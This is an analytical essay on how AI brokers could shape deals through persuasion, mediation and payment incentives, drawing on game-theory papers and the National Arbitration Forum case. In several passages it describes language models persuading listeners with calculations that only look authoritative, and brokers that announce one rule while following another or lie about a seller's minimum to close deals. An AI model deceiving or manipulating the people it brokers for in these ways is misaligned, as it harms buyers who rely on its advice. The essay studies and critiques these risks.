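Without advice, the buyer expects to get 0.3 × 100 = 30 for a price of 50, so he doesn't buy and both sides get 0. If the broker always tells him the truth, he buys 30% of the time. Each side gains 50 when he buys, so each expects to gain 15.

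The broker can do better for the seller by also recommending some bad machines. Suppose it recommends every sound machine and a share q of the bad ones, and the buyer knows this. After a recommendation, the probability that the machine is sound is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q). The buyer will pay 50 if this is at least one half (assuming he buys when it makes no difference to him), which holds for q up to 3/7. At q = 3/7, the broker recommends 60% of all machines, and half of those are sound. The seller expects 0.6 × 50 = 30. The buyer gains 50 on half of his purchases and loses 50 on the other half, so his expected gain is 0.

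If the broker recommended every machine, a buyer who knew this would ignore its recommendations. But a buyer who wrongly believes the broker is honest will buy every time. He loses 20 on average (0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 50 = −20), and the seller gets 50.

| What the broker does | What the buyer believes | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | Sound with probability 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends only sound machines | The truth about the rule | 15 | 15 |
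| Recommends sound machines and 3/7 of bad ones | The truth about the rule | 0 | 30 |
| Recommends every machine | That it recommends only sound ones | −20 | 50 |

The payoffs in each of the last three rows add up to 30, because every sound machine reaches the buyer. Selling him a bad one creates no value and moves 50 from him to the seller.

Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the general model. It has an informed sender, here the broker, and a receiver who has to act, here the buyer. The state ω is the fact that the receiver doesn't know. The prior μ(ω) is the probability that both give each state at the start. Before seeing the state, the sender commits to a signalling rule π(s|ω), which gives the probability of sending message s in state ω. The receiver knows the rule, hears the message and forms a posterior belief by Bayes' rule:

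μ(ω|s) = μ(ω)π(s|ω) / Σ μ(ω′)π(s|ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.

He then takes whatever action is best for him given that belief. In the machine case, the seller's best rule is π(recommend|sound) = 1 and π(recommend|bad) = 3/7. Under this rule, the buyer's belief that the machine is sound is 0.5 after a recommendation and 0 without one.

The posteriors must average to the prior, a condition called Bayes plausibility. Here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The sender can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition, so a graph of the seller's payoff against the buyer's belief that the machine is sound shows the best rule. The payoff is 0 below a belief of one half and 50 from there on. At the prior of 0.3, a straight line from the origin to the point where the payoff jumps to 50 has a height of 30. This is the most the seller can earn on average from any rule the buyer knows.

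A rational buyer who knows the rule can't do worse, on average, than he would without the broker, since he can ignore its messages. This guarantee is modest, because under the 3/7 rule he gets nothing from a broker that could have given him 15. The broker favors the seller without deceiving the buyer. A buyer who is wrong about the rule has no such guarantee. The seller gains 15 more than under full honesty if the buyer knows about the bias, and 35 more if he doesn't, so she has good reason to keep the rule hidden.

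The buyer's alternatives also limit what the broker can take. Suppose he can have any machine inspected for 5. Without the broker, he would pay for an inspection each time and expect to gain 0.3 × 50 − 5 = 10. With the broker, he will skip the inspection only if the risk of a bad machine is at most 10%, because an inspection that saves him 50 one time in ten is worth 5. The seller's best rule is then to recommend just one in 21 of the bad machines. The buyer expects to gain about 13.3 and the seller about 16.7. The option to inspect protects the buyer even though he never uses it, but only if he doubts the broker enough to consider using it.

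### When the broker informs the seller

A broker can also shift a deal by telling the seller about the buyer. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) worked out the full range of outcomes this can produce when a single seller names a price and each buyer takes it or leaves it.

Suppose an item costs nothing to make and has 18 potential buyers, six of whom value it at 1, six at 2 and six at 3. If the seller knows only these proportions, she charges everyone 2. Twelve people buy and she earns 24, an average of 4/3 across all 18, while a price of 1 or 3 would earn her 18. The six who value the item at 3 gain 1 each, so the average gain across all 18 is 1/3. The six who value it at 1 go without, although serving them would cost nothing.

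If the broker reveals each buyer's value, the seller charges exactly that. She earns 2 per buyer and the buyers gain nothing. This is the outcome that people usually fear when a platform knows a lot about them. But the broker can also sort the buyers into two groups and tell the seller only which group a buyer belongs to:

| Group | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Price | Seller earns | Buyers gain |
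|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 |

In group A, the seller earns 12 whether she sells to all twelve people at 1 or only to the six keener ones at 2, so she has no reason to refuse the lower price. In group B, she earns 12 at a price of 2 but only 9 at a price of 3, so she charges 2. She earns 24 in total, the same as without the broker, but everyone now gets the item. The buyers gain 12, or 2/3 each on average, which is twice what they gained before.

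No sorting can give the buyers more than 2/3 each on average, because the item is worth an average of 2 per buyer and the seller can always earn 4/3 by ignoring the broker. Bergemann and colleagues proved that every outcome is possible in which the buyers get at least 0, the seller gets at least 4/3, and together they get at most 2. In *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, Kuwahara (2026) found an error in a supporting proposition about sortings that attach one fixed price to each group. The error is in the version published in 2015 and does not affect the main result.

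A second sorting shows how fragile the buyers' gain can be. It puts all six buyers with value 1 in a group with two of value 2 and four of value 3, one buyer of value 2 with the remaining two of value 3, and the last three of value 2 by themselves. If the seller charges each group the lowest value found in it, she earns 24 and the buyers gain 12. If she charges each group the highest value, she again earns 24, but the buyers gain nothing. She has no reason to prefer either, so a casual suggestion from the broker could decide it. A broker acting for the buyers should therefore leave the seller slightly better off at the low price, for example by moving a few buyers with high values out of the group with the lowest price.

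The broker also has to learn the buyers' values, and it can't rely on asking them. In the first sorting, a buyer with value 3 is equally likely to pay 1 or 2, so he gains 1.5 on average. If he claimed a value of 1, he would always land in group A and gain 2. Bergemann and colleagues note that buyers have this reason to misreport even when the intermediary is on their side. A broker that knows the values from past deals doesn't face this problem, so it can help buyers in ways that a broker relying on what they tell it can't, and it can also hurt them more easily.

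Even a broker that favours buyers has to choose how to divide the gains among them. In the first sorting, the average gain is 0 for buyers with value 1, 0.5 for those with value 2 and 1.5 for those with value 3. In *Fair Price Discrimination*, Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2023) point out that many sortings give buyers the same total but divide it differently. In some, buyers with higher values gain less than buyers with lower values. They designed a sorting that gives up part of the total for a more even division.

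### Three degrees of commitment

So far the broker has followed a rule that the listener knows. If no rule binds the broker, its messages are cheap talk. A broker that serves the seller would then recommend every machine, because a recommendation can only help her. A buyer who understands this ignores the recommendations, and both sides get 0. The seller would therefore want the broker bound to a rule. The known 3/7 rule earns her 30 only because the broker can't secretly recommend the other bad machines.

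*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models, uses cheap talk as its standard of comparison because these models usually respond after seeing the relevant facts and can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. The same is true of most AI brokers today, unless the operator supplies the commitment in some other way.

Cheap talk can still convey information when the two sides' interests partly agree. In the classic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), the adviser knows a quantity and wants the listener's estimate to be somewhat too high. Suppose an item's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the broker wants the buyer to overestimate it by 12. According to *Truthful AI Advisors*, the broker can credibly tell him no more than whether the quality is above or below 26. He then estimates 63 if it is above and 13 if it is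 below. A broker with an item of exactly 26 would like him to believe 38, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to misreport the quality. With a bias of 4 the broker can credibly use four grades, and with a bias of 1 it can use seven. A more biased broker has to be vaguer for a sensible buyer to believe it.

*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) studies mediation, an arrangement between cheap talk and persuasion. The mediator commits to a rule for turning the sender's reports into messages, but can't check whether the reports are true. In this model the mediator serves the sender, so it isn't impartial in the sense the professional codes require. It resembles a platform that passes on sellers' claims in whatever way sells most.

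Their example is a product that suits one of two kinds of buyer. Say a laptop costs 1/3, and is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and 0 to anyone else. Two designers and a gamer are considering it, and all three believe it suits gamers with probability 0.2 and designers with probability 0.8. Each will buy if he believes the chance that it suits him is at least 1/3, so at first only the designers buy. If all three believed the chance that it suits gamers was 1/3, they would all buy.

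With cheap talk, the seller can't do better than two sales. With persuasion, the platform itself inspects each laptop. It gives a vague description of every gamers' laptop and half the designers' laptops, and labels the rest "for designers". A laptop with the vague description then has a 1/3 chance of suiting gamers, so everyone buys, and sales average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6.

This rule fails if the platform has to rely on the seller's word, because she would always report a gamers' laptop to get the vague description. The platform therefore has to make that report risky. When she reports a gamers' laptop, the platform labels it "for gamers" one time in three, which leaves her with one sale, and otherwise describes it vaguely. When she reports a designers' laptop, the platform describes it vaguely one time in three and otherwise labels it "for designers". Either report now brings her 7/3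 sales on average, so she has no reason to lie.

| Arrangement | Follows a known rule | Can check the facts | Seller's gain from the machine | Average laptop sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | Makes no difference | 0 | 2 |
| Mediation | Yes | No | 0 | 2.33 |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | 30 | 2.6 |

Corrao and Dai proved that, when the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does, mediation matches persuasion only where cheap talk does too. Mediation achieves nothing in the machine example because the seller always wants the buyer to be more confident, so no report would cost her a sale and make her other reports believable. The broker's influence there comes entirely from being able to inspect the machine. Anyone assessing a broker should therefore find out whether it checks what the parties tell it or only passes it on.

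A broker's reputation can partly bind it to a rule. Dughmi and Xu mention the usual argument that a sender who deals with people over a long period has to weigh today's gain against its future credibility. Secure hardware might also bind a broker, and Andrew Kydd's work on biased mediators explains when a mediator's known bias makes its statements easier to believe. Both are discussed below.

### Withholding that makes honesty safe

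In these examples the broker mostly withholds information to help the seller, but withholding can also help both sides. Roger Myerson showed that a mediator with no information, money or power of its own can make agreement more likely if each side can talk to it in confidence. Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani built a model of this in 2015, and *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested it.

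Two players have to divide 100. Each is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only his own type. Fighting destroys 30. A strong player who fights a weak one gets the remaining 70, while two players of the same type get 35 each. Weak players are therefore tempted to pretend to be strong, and strong players won't settle for half if they think the other is weak.

Each player privately tells the mediator his type, and everyone knows the rules the mediator then follows. If both report that they are weak, it proposes 50 each. If only one reports that he is strong, it offers him 70 with probability 5/8 and otherwise proposes 50 each. If both report that they are strong, half the time it proposes 50 each and half the time it refuses to mediate, which leads to a fight.

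A strong player who is offered 50 can't tell what the other player reported. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he faces another strong player is 4/7. Fighting would bring him 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 on average, so he may as well accept. A weak player expects 43.75 whether he admits his weakness or claims to be strong, so he may as well be honest. If everyone is honest and accepts, the players avoid a fight 87.5% of the time.

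Without the blurring, the mediator can achieve at most 80%. It would have to give a strong player 70 whenever the other player is weak, which makes pretending to be strong more attractive. To discourage that, it would have to refuse to mediate for four-fifths of the pairs in which both players report being strong, instead of half. The blurring makes false claims less rewarding, so the mediator can refuse less often.

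This mediator keeps what each side confides from the other, as its duty of confidentiality requires, but its rule is public and it has no interest of its own. The 3/7 rule for the machine is also public and mixes noise into the message, but all of its errors favour the seller. So noise in a broker's messages is not by itself evidence of manipulation. An auditor should check whether the parties know about the noise and whether one side systematically gains from it.

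The model may not apply directly to a simple sale, because in it each player's strength affects what the other would get from a fight. Casella and colleagues mention a similar model by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. In that model, each side's only secret is its own cost of fighting, and a mediator can't improve on direct talks. A buyer's limit of 120 is closer to that kind of secret. The seller would like to know it, but it doesn't change what she gets if they fail to agree.

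Casella and colleagues tested this with 144 people, mostly students, who played with real money at Columbia University. Everyone played 20 rounds by exchanging messages directly and 20 with a computer mediator whose rule stayed on a screen in the room. The mediator made weak players more honest. When players were equally likely to be strong or weak, weak players admitted their weakness to the other player 31% of the time and to the computer 57% of the time. When only a third of the players were strong, weak players admitted it to the other player 30% of the time and to the computer 64% of the time.

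But mediation didn't make the players fight any less. In the first version they reached agreement in 57% of direct talks and 55% of mediated ones, and in the second version in 49% and 46%. In theory, mediated talks could have reached agreement 87.5% of the time in the first version and 78% in the second. When participants played the mediator without a fixed rule, the rates were lower, at 50% and 40%.

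One cause was the remaining lies, which made the computer refuse more often to mediate. Another was that strong players who had reported honestly turned down more than a third of the equal splits they were offered. As the calculation above shows, a strong player is exactly indifferent between accepting 50 and refusing, so he does better by refusing if he expects even a little lying. People also lost little by choosing wrongly, so they had little reason to learn.

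A designer could give up some theoretical performance for a rule that leaves people clearly better off when they accept. The unblurred rule that promises 80% is in theory less sensitive to small lies, but the experiment didn't test it. The rule in the second version also used no blurring, and its results were still disappointing, so a simpler rule may not be enough. The experiment does support the idea that people confide more in a neutral intermediary, so an AI broker will probably hear more of the truth than the parties tell each other, regardless of how it uses that information.

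### Language models as persuaders

The formal model assumes that the receiver already knows the rule, but in ordinary conversation someone would have to tell the buyer about it. This leaves open whether an AI broker could persuade people this way in practice. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models describe their own rule as part of the pitch. A model selling a car might tell the listener to assume that, if the car is bad, the model has an 80% chance of lying and a 20% chance of being honest. It then describes the car and explains why buying still makes sense.

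In one set-up, the persuader had the relevant probabilities and payoffs, and other language models played the listeners. GPT-5 succeeded in 98% of cases when it used this method and showed its calculations, compared with 63% with a simple pitch and 61% with standard rhetorical techniques. In a larger trial of 1,000 cases, where the listener knew the theory of Bayesian persuasion, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 98%, compared with 21% and 38% for the two alternatives.

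Whether the calculations were correct had some effect on the listeners. With a listener that knew the theory, correct calculations persuaded in 80% of cases and incorrect ones in 56%. But calculations about irrelevant quantities, laid out in the same way, persuaded in 75%, so much of the effect seems to come from how a calculation looks. Human judges reacted similarly. He and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages, and the researchers preferred the ones based on Bayesian persuasion 63% of the time. Some said the calculations gave a sense of authority even when they hadn't checked them. However, the judges had no purchase of their own at stake.

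More important for a broker, nothing makes the persuader follow the rule it describes. A broker could tell the buyer that it recommends 3/7 of the bad machines and then recommend all of them. The buyer would accept every time, and his expected payoff would be −20, the same as if he had believed the broker to be honest. Announcing a rule may even do harm, because a broker that admits that it sometimes lies can seem unusually frank.

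Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far models could shift the opinion of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on disputed claims, using a scale from 1 to 7. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved it by 0.23 points on average with a single message and by 1.27 over three rounds. A broker that talks with the parties at length may therefore have much more influence than one that sends a single proposal. Cheng and You also trained a very small model with reinforcement learning that rewarded successful persuasion, and the shift it produced over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Rewarding a broker for closed deals could similarly make it more persuasive.

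The size of these shifts suggests that the listeners weren't behaving like the theory's rational receiver, whose beliefs must average out to his prior. A persuader who always argues for the same side can't keep moving such a receiver's beliefs in that direction. The results also varied greatly with the listener. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved another small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. Forty-five people reviewed some of the conversations and found the listener's reactions broadly reasonable, but the persuaders never tried to persuade those people. The experiments show that models of 2025 could already construct this kind of argument, and the much stronger models of late 2026 can presumably do it better, but they didn't measure how much a broker would shift a real buyer.

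### Where real people depart from the model

The reassuring result about the machine, that an informed, rational buyer can't lose from having a broker, holds only if he starts from the right prior, knows the rule and updates correctly. People often fail at each of these.

Wording can change the buyer's prior. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to include framing, meaning general language that carries no information about the particular item but still changes what people expect of it. Suppose the broker opens by praising the seller's workshop, and the buyer comes to think that 40% of its machines are sound when the true figure is still 30%. The broker can then recommend every sound machine and two-thirds of the bad ones, and tell the buyer that this is its rule. He works out that a recommended machine is sound with probability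 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5, and buys. At the true figure of 30%, his expected payoff is about −8.3 and the seller's is 38.3. He is worse off than with no broker, even though the broker described its rule truthfully and he calculated correctly.

A broker would need to predict how people react to different wording, and language models may be fairly good at this. Dütting and colleagues showed 55 people a clothing brand's slogan and product description and asked them to compare pairs of qualities the clothes might have. GPT-5.2's estimates of what a target customer would believe came very close to the group's. The test covered one brand and one description, and an estimate for a group can be wrong for an individual. Still, a company could test thousands of phrasings on a model before any customer saw one.

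People also update imperfectly even when they know the rule. Casella and colleagues note that laboratory studies of Bayesian persuasion have repeatedly found that inexperienced participants struggle with the task. Mistakes can favour either side. A suspicious buyer might refuse good recommendations, which also hurts the seller. Simulations with perfectly rational buyers would miss both kinds of error, and *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) argues for simulating how people actually decide. An operator estimating how far its broker could shift a deal should calculate this for a buyer who trusts too much as well as for a perfectly rational one.

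Finally, a buyer usually has to infer the rule from experience. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) bound how much the sender loses when the receiver has to do this. The bound grows with the number of different signals and shrinks as the receiver's best actions become more distinct. So a broker that wants people to understand its rule should use few different messages and make their consequences clear.

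Most buyers of machines, houses or used cars don't deal with the same broker often enough to learn how it decides what to recommend. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether the broker follows the 3/7 rule or recommends everything. Half of the machines he buys will be bad in the first case and 70% in the second. To tell these apart with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the problem, he would need to buy about 50 machines. A platform or regulator that collects the results of many buyers could do it in a day. A promise to recommend only sound machines is much easier to check, because a single recommended machine that turns out to be bad disproves it.

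## Finding out who pays the broker and what it gains

A buyer who meets a broker only once can't learn from experience how it makes decisions, but someone can often find out beforehand who gains from them. A designer or an auditor can then check whether the broker steers agreements in that party's favor, though a financial interest doesn't prove that it does.

The operator collects the fee, not the language model, but the operator's interest can influence the model in several ways. The operator may write instructions that favour a paying party, which experiments with sponsored books examine (discussed below), or give the model the seller's evidence and leave out the buyer's. The broker can also become biased without anyone intending it. Suppose a company tries ten versions of its broker on live deals and keeps the one that earns the most. If the company's income comes mainly from sellers,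 who stay when prices are high, that version will probably favour sellers, and someone reading its instructions might find nothing wrong with them.

### Tracing the interests

Anyone choosing or judging a broker should find out who deploys it, who writes its instructions, who pays and what event triggers the payment, who will return with more business, and who keeps the data. The answers can involve several companies. In the sale, the buyer sees only a chat window, but an online marketplace might deploy the broker while a software firm writes its instructions. The seller might pay 3% of the price at closing. The customer both firms most want to keep might be a dealer with 500 items a year, and a lender might buy the records afterwards.

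Contracts and price lists show the fees. A reviewer also needs the current and earlier versions of the broker's instructions, and the measure the operator uses to choose between versions. A count of cases per customer shows which customers return. The data terms matter most when the broker is free, because the limit of 120 that the buyer confided is worth money to anyone who hopes to sell to him next year.

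The National Arbitration Forum, a Minnesota company that ran arbitrations between creditors and consumers, is an example of what these questions can reveal. Credit card companies often named it in the small print of their contracts, and it told the public that it was "not affiliated with any party". Minnesota sued it in July 2009. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint*, a group of New York investment funds called Accretive had paid $42 million, through new funds under a different name, for 40% of the company that ran the Forum's operations. Accretive also owned 68.7% of a debt collection business tied to the law firm Mann Bracken. Firms that merged into Mann Bracken had filed 58% of the Forum's 214,000 consumer claims in 2006, the year before the investment. While planning the deal, a Forum executive proposed holding the stake through a fund, with "no public information connecting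 Accretive with the fund".

The Minnesota Attorney General also alleged that the Forum, which wrote its own code of procedure, gave companies sample clauses that named it as arbitrator. It paid commissions to some staff for getting those clauses into contracts and for persuading companies to file claims. The company that ran its operations received a monthly fee plus a "success fee" tied to revenue. Before investing, the funds got detailed data on claim volumes and judgment trends.

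Most consumers would have appeared before the Forum once, while a bank might file thousands of claims. *'Arbitration' or 'Arbitrary'* (Bland, 2009), congressional testimony by a lawyer who had fought many arbitration clauses in court, reports that one bank paid the Forum at least $5 million between 1998 and 2000 and won 99.6% of its 50,000 collection cases there in that period.

That high win rate can't settle whether the Forum favored lenders, since most people who receive a debt claim don't respond to it. The Forum replied that lenders won 93.8% of debt cases in arbitration and over 96% in court, according to Claims Journal's *Minnesota AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Firm* (2009). Bland answers that a court should still ask for proof of the debt when the consumer doesn't appear, and that the Forum's arbitrators usually awarded whatever the creditor claimed.

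Comparing arbitrators within the Forum is more informative. Bland cites a newspaper's analysis of one year of cases. The ten busiest arbitrators handled nearly three-fifths of the work and found for the consumer 1.6% of the time, while those with three cases or fewer did so 38% of the time. The Forum may have sent its work to people who favoured creditors, but the busy arbitrators may also have handled large batches of undisputed claims.

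In Bland's account, the arbitrator Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor, awarded a consumer $48,000, and the Forum then removed her from 11 other cases involving the same card company after the company objected. The Forum told the parties that she had a scheduling conflict, but when she asked, the case administrator agreed that the ruling was the likely reason. Nobody had to tell arbitrators to favour the card company, because the Forum could stop using those who didn't. A company selects in much the same way if it keeps only the version of its AI broker that earns the most.

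The Forum denied the allegations, as Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009) notes, and they were never tested at trial. The Forum settled less than a week after it was sued, according to MPR News' *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* (2009), and gave up consumer arbitration nationwide.

The Forum's arbitrators could impose an award on someone who never replied, whereas a mediator needs both parties to agree. A biased mediator can therefore do less damage to a party who knows what the deal is worth and is free to walk away, but the damage is harder to detect. Researchers could count the Forum's awards because California makes arbitration providers publish data on their cases. A mediated sale has no winner to count, and a price of 118 looks suspicious only to someone who knows the seller would have taken 80.

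### What each payment rule rewards

The table lists five common ways of paying a broker. The signs in the last column are reasons to investigate, but each could have an innocent cause.

| Payment rule | Which way it pushes | How that would show |
|---|---|---|
| One party pays a fixed fee | Towards terms that keep that party as a customer | The price changes when the other party pays in an otherwise identical case |
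| Both parties pay equally | Towards whichever party brings more cases | Frequent users get better terms than first-time users in the same position |
| Fee per closed deal | Towards any agreement, at the expense of whoever gives way more easily | Few talks fail, and some people accept less than they could have got elsewhere |
| Commission on the price | Slightly towards a high price and strongly towards closing | Sales are quick, and the broker rarely advises the seller to wait |
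| Flat subscription | Towards whoever subscribes, and towards little effort on hard cases | Terms improve for subscribers who are about to renew, and difficult cases stall |

Equal fees can still give the operator a reason to favor one side. If each side pays 2 per case, a dealer with 500 sales a year pays 1,000, while each of his buyers pays 2 once. The operator therefore loses far more if the dealer leaves than if any one buyer does. Equal fees remove this incentive only when both sides are about equally likely to come back, as two companies that trade with each other regularly might be.

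A broker paid a flat fee per closed deal earns the same whether the price is 82 or 118, so its operator has no reason to prefer either party. But the broker still has a reason to press whichever party gives way more easily, and to keep quiet about better offers elsewhere.

A commission on the price only weakly aligns the broker's interests with the seller's. Suppose the broker earns 3%, and the buyer is ready to pay 100 but will walk away for good if the broker asks for too much. The broker earns 3 at a price of 100 and 3.54 at 118, so it benefits from holding out for 118 only if the chance of losing the buyer is below about 15%. The seller gains 20 at the lower price and 38 at the higher one, so she should hold out as long as that chance is below 47%. If the chance is between 15% and 47%, the broker does better by talking her into accepting 100, even though she should refuse it.

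Human estate agents face the same choice when they sell a client's home, but when they sell their own, they keep the whole price. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared the two kinds of sale. Controlling for the homes' observable features, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 home, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent who personally keeps 1.5% of the price would earn only about $170 from getting that much more for a client, which is little incentive to spend another week and a half on showings. Han and Hong (2014) cite an earlier study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas that found the same pattern.

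The gap could have other explanations. Agents may own better homes, or keep them in better condition, in ways that don't appear in the data. They may be under less pressure to move, and patient sellers tend to get more. They may also work harder on their own sales, which would still fail clients but wouldn't mislead anyone. Levitt and Syverson's best evidence against the first two explanations is that the gap was wider where clients knew less relative to their agents, a pattern that better homes or more patience wouldn't obviously produce. But their study observed sales and not conversations, so it can't show that agents talked clients into accepting too little.

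The result only partly applies to an AI broker. Another ten days of messages cost an operator almost nothing, so it has less reason to hurry than an agent who gives up weekends to show the house. But waiting still risks losing the sale, and the broker still knows more than its client, probably by a wider margin than a human agent does. An operator could also run the comparison as a test, by checking whether its broker recommends waiting more often when the operator owns the item.

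### Why a broker that only wants a deal is hard to believe

A fee per closed deal also makes the broker less useful. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Andrew Kydd argues that a mediator who cares only about reaching agreement won't be believed when it matters most, but one known to favour you can be. He was writing about wars, but the argument also applies to sales.

Suppose the buyer values the item at 120, and the seller's minimum is equally likely to be 80 or 100. The buyer makes one offer, of either 85 or 105. An offer of 85 gains him 35 but succeeds only half the time, so his average gain is 17.5. An offer of 105 always succeeds and gains him 15. Without help he offers 85, and half the deals fail. If he knew the seller's minimum, he would offer 85 when it was 80 and 105 when it was 100, and his average gain would be (35 + 15) / 2 = 25.

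A broker paid per closed deal has an incentive to get the buyer to offer 105, so it always tells him that the seller's minimum is 100. If he believes this, he gets 15, which is less than he would get without a broker. A buyer who knows how the broker is paid should therefore ignore its claim about the minimum, which means he also ignores it when the minimum really is 100.

| What the buyer hears | Buyer expects | Seller expects | Deals that close |
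|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a claim that he ignores | 17.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| The truth | 25 | 5 | 100% |
| Always "100", and he believes it | 15 | 15 | 100% |

The argument depends on the broker's information sometimes being wrong, as it is for Kydd's mediator. A broker that knew the seller's minimum was 80 would lose nothing by telling the truth, because an offer of 85 would close the deal. But suppose its estimate is right nine times in ten and points to 80. If it reports 80, the buyer offers 85 and the deal fails one time in ten. If it reports 100, he offers 105 and the deal always closes. A broker that cares only about closing the deal will therefore lie every time to avoid even this small risk.

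A broker on the buyer's side also cares about the price he pays, so it will report 80 when it thinks he can get a deal by paying 85. He can then believe it when it reports 100. It doesn't have to favour him by much. Suppose it earns 5 per deal plus a share w of his gain. When its estimate points to 80, it can expect to earn 0.9 × (5 + 35w) by being honest and 5 + 15w by lying, so it does better by being honest once w is above about 3%. If its estimates were right 99% of the time, a share of about 0.25% would be enough. In Kydd's formulas, too, the bias the mediator needs shrinks towards zero as its information improves. The credibility problem is therefore smallest for the best-informed brokers, provided the buyer knows how accurate they are.

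The seller has reason to accept a broker who favours the buyer. She expects 5 when the buyer hears the truth and only 2.5 when he ignores the broker, because a seller whose minimum is 100 can sell only if someone convinces the buyer of it. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002), an earlier draft of the article, gives the example of the Kosovo war in 1999. NATO wanted to convince Serbia that it would invade. It accepted a mediator from Russia, which sympathised with Serbia, because the Serbian leader would believe a Russian. The draft adds that even a party with a weak position may accept such a mediator if refusing would suggest it had something to hide.

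Kydd contrasts this with the Falklands crisis of 1982, when the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, correctly told Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight, and they didn't believe him. Haig admitted that he sympathised with Britain. The comparison is therefore between a mediator who favoured the listener and one who favoured the other side, and it doesn't test Kydd's more surprising claim, about mediators who favour nobody. Kydd also cites a study by Patrick Regan, in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones, and one by Christopher Gelpi, in which a challenger allied to the mediator did worse in a crisis. As Kydd concedes, many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers that could reward or punish their allies, so they may not have relied on being believed.

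Kydd's model covers only one of a mediator's tasks, which is warning one side that the other won't give way. A mediator who spots that early delivery is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 2 can propose it, and both can judge the proposal for themselves. The model also takes the mediator's information as given. Kydd notes that a party who would bluff to the other side would also bluff to the mediator, so he assumes the mediator learns from research or intelligence services instead. A broker for ordinary sales depends much more on what people confide. The seller has no reason to admit to 80 if the broker is on the buyer's side, so the bias that makes a broker believable can also leave it knowing less. Kydd raises a similar problem, that the people who know the other side best often sympathise with it.

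This is the best argument for impartial mediators. The laboratory experiment by Casella and colleagues gives it some support, because players confided more in a neutral computer than in each other. The field evidence is also more mixed than Kydd's citations suggest. In a 2006 study of international crises, Robert Rauchhaus concluded that biased mediators can be effective but impartial ones generally do better.

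A mediator who favours no one also has a reason to tell the truth if they have a reputation to protect or will have to answer for a false statement. Kydd's model leaves this out because it assumes a single conversation in which the mediator faces no penalty for lying.

For AI brokers, the most important objection to Kydd's argument is that software can follow a fixed rule even when that means letting talks fail, as the computer did in the experiment by Casella and colleagues. Kydd calls such a mediator an automaton and doubts that any real one could behave that way, since a diplomat who wants peace won't deliberately allow a war. An operator can make its broker credible without making it biased by binding it to report its honest estimate and letting outsiders verify this. If the operator can't offer that proof and earns a fee per deal, the buyer should treat the broker's claim that "she won't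 go below 100" as a sales technique.

### When the broker sets its own fees

Kydd's neutral mediator wants too many deals, but a broker that can choose its own fees may want too few. In *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Fan, Shen and colleagues worked out what a mediator would do if it cared only about its revenue.

In their model, the seller knows the quality of her item, and better items cost her more to supply. The buyer knows how keen he is, and the item is worth more to him if he is keener or its quality is higher. The mediator knows neither fact at the start. It can talk to each party in private over any number of rounds and charge fees along the way. At the end it recommends trading or not, and names one price for the buyer and another for the seller. If they trade, it keeps the difference. Either party can leave at any time, and the mediator always follows the procedure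 it announced.

Fan and colleagues first prove that the mediator can earn no more from long conversations than it could by asking each party for one report and then making one recommendation.

They then prove that the mediator can't make an informative recommendation that both parties want to follow while also getting both to report honestly. Whatever the mediator recommends, a seller wants to trade if the payment exceeds her cost and refuses if it falls short. If the payment depended on the quality she reported, she would report whichever quality paid best, so every seller who trades has to receive the same amount. At that amount, only sellers with cheaper, lower-quality items want to trade. The buyer can therefore infer that an item is poor if the mediator recommends trading and good if it recommends against. He would rather have the items that the mediator advises against, and because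 no price makes him follow both kinds of advice, the mediator can only recommend every trade or none.

This result is strict, partly because of how Fan and colleagues define following the advice. They require that a buyer who hears "don't trade" wouldn't want the item even if the seller were willing to go ahead. When they relax the assumptions in either of two ways, the mediator can give useful advice again.

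In the first variation, every item costs the seller the same. The mediator then recommends only items above a certain quality, and sets that threshold higher for less keen buyers. In one example, quality and keenness each lie between 1 and 2, an item is worth quality times keenness to the buyer, and it costs the seller 2. A buyer with a keenness of 1.6 would gain from any item with a quality above 1.25, but the mediator recommends only those above 1.67, charges him 2.83 and gives the seller 2. The mediator recommends every item to the keenest buyers, who pay only 2.50 because the recommendation gives them no useful information about quality.

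The seller only recovers her cost, so she gains nothing. On average across all buyers and items in this example, the mediator takes half of the possible gains from trade and the buyers keep a quarter. The remaining quarter is lost because the mediator turns away worthwhile deals to keep its prices up.

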